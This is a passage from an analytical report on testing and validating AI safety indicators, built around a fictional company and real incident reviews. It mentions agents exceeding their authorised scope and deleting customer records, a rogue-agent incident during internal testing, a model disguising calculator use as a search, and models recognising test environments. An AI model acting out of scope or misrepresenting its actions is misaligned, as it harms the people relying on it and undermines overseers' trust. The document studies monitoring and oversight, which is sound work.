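According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It also wants them to trace the misbehaviour to its cause and ask whether the planned fixes address it. This would explain a single incident well. A tester who wants to compare incidents, or try an indicator that nobody has thought of yet, needs further information. For the week before an agent wiped a customer's records, the fictional company's review might contain these entries:

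| Item | Example | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated readings | 4 per 10,000 sessions as staff saw it on Monday at 9 a.m., later corrected to 7 | Separates what staff could have known from what they learned afterwards |
| Denominators | 50,000 sessions and the number of customers, with the share of logs that the company kept | Allows rates by session or by customer |
| Quiet-period rate | The indicator fired in 20 of 200 quiet weeks | Gives the false-alarm rate |
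| Metric versions | The definition, threshold and grader in use that week, with the agents' model and instructions | Shows whether two readings are comparable |
| Near misses | 20 attempted deletions that staff stopped in the past year | Adds reference events |
| Decisions | Who saw the reading, what they did and their reasons at the time | Shows whether a warning would have helped |

Most of this is easy to record at the time and very hard to recover later. Denominators and versions each take one line in a log. Quiet-period rates take more work because somebody has to run the same measurement on ordinary weeks, and an organisation recovering from an incident has little interest in studying them. The reasons behind decisions are sensitive because they can embarrass staff or expose the company to lawsuits.

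The 2025 and 2026 reviews are strongest on dates. OpenAI times dozens of events in the Hugging Face incident to the minute, and Anthropic dates its faults precisely enough to compare them with complaints. But none of the reviews reports how often any indicator appeared in quiet periods. OpenAI changed its searches during the investigation, so their results cannot simply be added to its earlier figures.

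### Reporting rules and public databases

Few laws require companies to keep such a record. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Küsters points out that the duty applies to models on the market, and that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test, and most of the agents used a model that was never on sale. A small share ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, so the duty might extend to them, but that would be an odd reason for the law to cover the incident. Küsters wants the AI Office to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from tests before release. He cites aviation as an example to follow, because independent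 investigators there cover test flights as well as certified operations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a similar gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not cover the OpenAI incident. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Such monitoring could produce the readings that a backtest needs, if developers had to keep the results for ordinary runs as well as alarming ones.

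Other states have followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all address incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

A duty to report only serious incidents gives testers reference events but no near misses or quiet weeks to compare them with. Voluntary disclosure can fill part of this gap. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. A rise in reports after such a change may mean only that staff have started to use the new process, as with airline reporting programs.

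Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draw largely on news coverage. They are reasonable sources of reference events from outside one's own company. They are unsuitable for measuring lead times without further research, because a news story can appear weeks after the first signal. They also cannot be used to calculate incident rates, since press reports rarely include the number of sessions a company ran or its metric values. Incidents that companies keep private are usually missing.

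Two developments might provide better evidence. The Next Web reports that 15 US states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, which should keep the records of this incident intact for investigators, though researchers may not get access to them. It also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could test their own indicators on traces from an incident, but they would also need a random sample of traces from ordinary runs to learn how often those indicators give false alarms.

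## Testing on new events and deciding what the indicator may support

People at the organisation may remember even the held-out events, but nobody can fit an indicator to events that have not happened yet. After the backtest, the organisation should therefore register a prediction by writing down what it expects the indicator to do next and saving a dated copy that nobody can edit unnoticed. It should later compare the prediction with what happened.

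The registered prediction should specify the metric, threshold, period, expected hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a simple forecast to beat. The simplest is that next year will look like this one.

The fictional company could check its false-alarm rate much sooner than its hit rate. Its 24 customers provide 96 customer-weeks of data every four weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the indicator would fire about ten times in that period, and twenty firings would suggest that the rate had changed. But the company has only about one incident a month, so after a year and about 12 new incidents, the 95% interval for the hit rate would still be about 50 percentage points wide.

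### OpenAI's forecasts for new models

In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the steps:

1. They draw messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
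2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automatic grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The share of replies that it flags for each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Eleven of the 20 kinds concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging users to depend on the model. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to work in the background. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. They left out business accounts, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

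OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger.

The researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers only nine kinds of content. The other assumed each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

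| Question | Deployment Simulation | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rate rise or fall? 13 cases that changed at least 1.5 times | 12 right (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 right (54%) |
| The same, all 27 cases | 20 right (74%) | Challenging Prompts: 16 right (59%) |
| How high was GPT-5.4's rate? 9 kinds of content | Closer for 6 | Challenging Prompts: closer for 3 |
| The same, all 20 kinds | Closer for 11 | No change: closer for 9 |

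The 92% figure pools three releases, and only four of its 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by 1.5 times or more, so someone deciding whether to release a model should expect accuracy closer to the 74% figure.

The simulation did not beat the "no change" forecast overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that it has a fixed bias, which matters most when rates change little. A tester should expect the same pattern with a safety indicator. A forecast of "same as last month" is hard to beat in a stable period, so a test can show the indicator's value only when something changes.

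### Registered forecasts and later findings

The researchers registered only the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and they did so twice. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, they found and corrected two errors. One was a typing mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was.

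In the table, *p* is the chance of doing at least this well if the simulation had no advantage.

| Version | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better for 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | Better for 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing results | Better for 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better for 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | Better for 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better for 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

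Williams and colleagues publish all three rows, though a company could have published only the April row and claimed a decisive win over its old test. They made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not call the last result a confirmation. Anyone who registers a prediction should also keep every version.

The best-known result is retrospective. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.1's release and ran an automated search of the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have caught it. However, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was an easy case. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence.

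The registered forecast for the same behaviour was the method's worst for GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been more accurate, since the actual rate was only about three times that.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. Without these errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software generated replies differently from the live service. They say they have since fixed this, but only forecasts for another release can show whether the fix worked.

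They also registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten would be only 0.5%. The search found nothing new, which supports the prediction only if the search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, as the researchers assumed.

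The method cannot forecast very rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The fictional company has about 2.6 million sessions and 12 incidents a year, or one incident in about 217,000 sessions. The company could use a simulation to forecast how often a new model will act out of scope, which happens several times in 10,000 sessions, but probably not how often the model will wipe a customer's records.

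Simulating agents is harder because a test must not let an unreleased model touch real files. OpenAI had another model make up the responses of the agents' tools. A judge model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones at first mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The bank Nubank also simulates its customer-service agents before release, using synthetic tool responses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes the simulation as an aid to development decisions and relies on live evaluation to decide whether to deploy.

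### When an alarm led somebody to act

Staff who can see an indicator, either in a forward test or during the past operations that a backtest covers, may prevent an accident because the indicator fired.

In the company's comparison, the indicator fired before 9 of 12 incidents and in 20 of 200 quiet weeks. Suppose staff halted the agents after 6 of those 20 firings, and no incident followed. Each of the six could have been a false alarm or a correct warning of an incident that the halt prevented.

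| How the tester counts the six halts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 9 of 12 (75%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 7.5 |
| All incidents averted | 15 of 18 (83%) | 14 of 194 (7%) | About 11.5 |

The true value is probably closer to 7.5. An incident follows about 7% of the indicator's firings at this company, so six ordinary firings would have led to about 0.4 incidents. Staff may have halted the agents when the signs looked worst, which would raise that number, but showing that all six halts prevented incidents would take separate evidence.

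The 200 weeks are also only a sample of the year's 1,236 quiet weeks. If halts were equally common in the rest, there were about 37 in all. Counting every one as an averted incident would mean the company had been heading for 49 incidents instead of 12. The tester should be suspicious of a total like that and look up every halt in the year.

The tester should record these cases in a separate category, "fired, staff acted, outcome unknown", and report the likelihood ratio both ways. Each entry should give the date, the action and what staff found when they looked. If they found an agent with permission to delete customer records trying to do so, the case is a near miss and can be added to the reference events. If they found nothing wrong, it is a false alarm. Someone who does not know whether the indicator fired should make this judgment, using rules the company wrote beforehand.

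The company may also be able to find out what would have happened by letting copies of the halted session continue in isolation, with simulated tools. One run that ends in a deletion would not prove that the original session would have ended the same way, but 15 such runs out of 20 would be strong evidence.

Without this category, a good indicator looks worse the more staff rely on it. Suppose 12 incidents would occur if staff did not intervene, the indicator fires before 9 of them, and staff prevent 8 of those 9. Only 4 incidents occur, and the indicator fired before 1 of them, so its recorded hit rate is 25%. The 8 warnings that helped staff prevent incidents count as false alarms.

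Some cases will stay unresolved. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Nobody can observe what the model would have done if released on schedule, so the tests behind the decision cannot be scored as a hit or a false alarm.

### Indicators from design assumptions

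Some safety engineers doubt that past accidents can validate an indicator, because the next accident will be different and the system has changed since the last one. Leveson argues that studying past events can identify only the kinds of event that have already occurred. Estimates of accident likelihood are also unreliable when the technology is new. One type of event involving the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was assumed to occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

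Leveson's alternative is to derive indicators from the assumptions of the design. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) summarise the approach in four steps:

1. **Identify vulnerabilities.** Engineers list the hazards and work out how each could arise. A necessary action might be missing, for example, or come too late or stop too soon.
2. **Identify the existing controls and their assumptions.** Each control works only if certain things are true of the equipment, the people and the organisation.
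3. **Develop indicators.** For each assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, engineers choose something that would show it failing, and decide how and when to check it.
4. **Plan actions.** They decide in advance what to do if the assumption fails.

Leveson asks whether an assumption could fail, but does not estimate how likely that is. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an independent authority to review safety decisions. Its value depended on the assumption that engineers would submit their decisions for review. They might stop if reviews took too long, so Leveson suggests tracking how long approvals take. If approvals slow down, somebody finds out why and speeds them up.

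She also applies the approach to the 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, Germany. Both aircraft carried equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. The designers assumed that pilots would obey it even if a controller disagreed, and that airlines would train them to do so. Another assumption, for the system as a whole, was that two controllers would be on duty. But the control centre had for some time left one controller alone at night, and for a long time the airline involved had not trained its pilots to obey the equipment over a controller. Leveson argues that these broken assumptions could have served as warnings.

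The approach avoids overfitting to known accidents and can produce indicators for a system that has never had an accident. The Davis-Besse case supports the approach, because counting the nozzles on the vessel lid that staff had actually seen would have tested the assumption that failed there.

However, there is little evidence that it prevents accidents. Leveson recorded the assumptions behind the collision-avoidance system with reasonable effort, but she calls this experience anecdotal and "clearly not scientific proof". In a trial at a drinking-water plant, a related method found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new, and staff adopted 14. This shows that the method finds signs experienced staff consider worth watching, but not that those signs appear before accidents. The Überlingen example was also worked out after the collision. Other control centres may have left one controller alone on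 thousands of uneventful nights, and without a count of those nights nobody can say how strong a warning this staffing was.

Backtests are useful even though the next accident may differ from past ones. Accidents often repeat the mechanism of an earlier event, as Three Mile Island and the crash of TWA Flight 514 did. A backtest can also rule out a bad indicator, whether or not the next accident is new. An indicator that fires in a third of quiet weeks will exhaust the staff, and there is little reason to use one that stayed flat before the failures it was designed to detect.

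The two approaches work well together. The fictional company can derive its indicator from the assumption that agents stay in scope, then test whether the indicator detects breaches of that assumption, which are far more common than lost records. Auditors could read a random sample of sessions each month and compare their count of out-of-scope actions with the indicator's. Staff could also run a test agent that deliberately opens the wrong folders and check that the indicator's count rises. Neither test requires an accident, but they don't show how often an out-of-scope action leads to a loss. The company has to estimate that from its hazard assessment and incident records.

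### The decision

A test result should change the claims in the safety case. The company should set the thresholds between the rows of this table before it sees the result.

| Decision | Result that leads to it | What the safety case may say |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | New events confirm the registered hit rate and false-alarm rate, and staff had time to act | The indicator supports the claim, with its hit rate and interval stated |
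| Change the threshold | Readings rise before events but stop just short of the threshold, or staff cannot investigate all the false alarms | The new threshold is untested until new events arrive |
| Narrow the claim | The indicator detects one mechanism and misses another | The indicator supports the claim for the first mechanism only |
| Use only with other evidence | The likelihood ratio looks useful but comes from few events, or its interval reaches nearly to 1 | A firing prompts an investigation, and silence alone supports nothing |
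| Retire | The indicator fires about as often in quiet periods as before events, with enough events to tell | Other evidence must support the claim, or the company withdraws it |

The company's indicator caught the clear cases of agents exceeding their scope but missed most of the others, which suggests the company should claim only that it detects clear cases. But the company used nearly all of those cases to set the threshold, so it should use the indicator only with other evidence until the indicator has done well on new incidents.

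OpenAI narrowed a claim in this way six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the card's change log, the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's simulation method belongs in the "use only with other evidence" row, and the company calls it a complement to adversarial testing.

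A safety case usually relies on an indicator not firing, because that is what operators see nearly all the time. At the company, a week without a firing lowers the chance of an incident from 1% to about 0.3%. That is useful, but if the safety case requires a chance below 0.1%, this indicator can't support it even if every test goes well.

### Recording a miss

When an incident occurs without a warning, the company should add it to the safety case next to the claim that relied on the indicator. The entry for one of the company's misses might read: "An agent deleted customer records. In the week before, the indicator was at 3.9 per 10,000 sessions, below the threshold of 5, so it did not fire. The incident affects the claim that agents stay within their authorised scope. That claim is suspended for agents with permission to delete, pending review."

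Leveson recommends finding out why the indicators failed to warn, and the answer determines the next step:

- **Nobody checked the reading.** The indicator may be fine, and the company has to fix the reporting.
- **The reading rose but stayed below the threshold.** The company can consider a lower threshold, and should work out how many more false alarms it would bring.
- **The reading did not move.** The incident probably had a mechanism that the indicator does not measure. The company should narrow the claim and look for an indicator of that mechanism.

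In the last case, Leveson would also ask why nobody identified the missing indicator earlier, because the same gap in the analysis may have hidden other assumptions.

An indicator with a registered hit rate of 75% should miss a quarter of incidents, so one miss does not refute it. Two misses in a row would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and three about 1.6%. The company should decide beforehand how many misses it will accept. If its safety case treats the absence of a warning as proof of safety, however, a single miss refutes that claim, and the company should correct the wording at once.

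### When to repeat the test

A test result applies to the system as it was during the test. The company should repeat the test after it changes the model, the agents' instructions or tools, or the indicator's definition or grader. It should also repeat the test after every incident, whether or not the indicator fired. Leveson calls planned changes signposts and recommends deciding in advance what to do when each one occurs.

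The company should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule, because a model's behaviour can drift without a planned change. In OpenAI's data, the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within deployments. Tests can also become outdated as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a newer model may recognise that a test environment is artificial even if it seemed realistic to an older model, and recommends continually checking whether results still hold in deployment.

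Checking the false-alarm rate takes little effort, so the company could do it every month. It could repeat the full test once a year and after each change of model, registering a new prediction each time.
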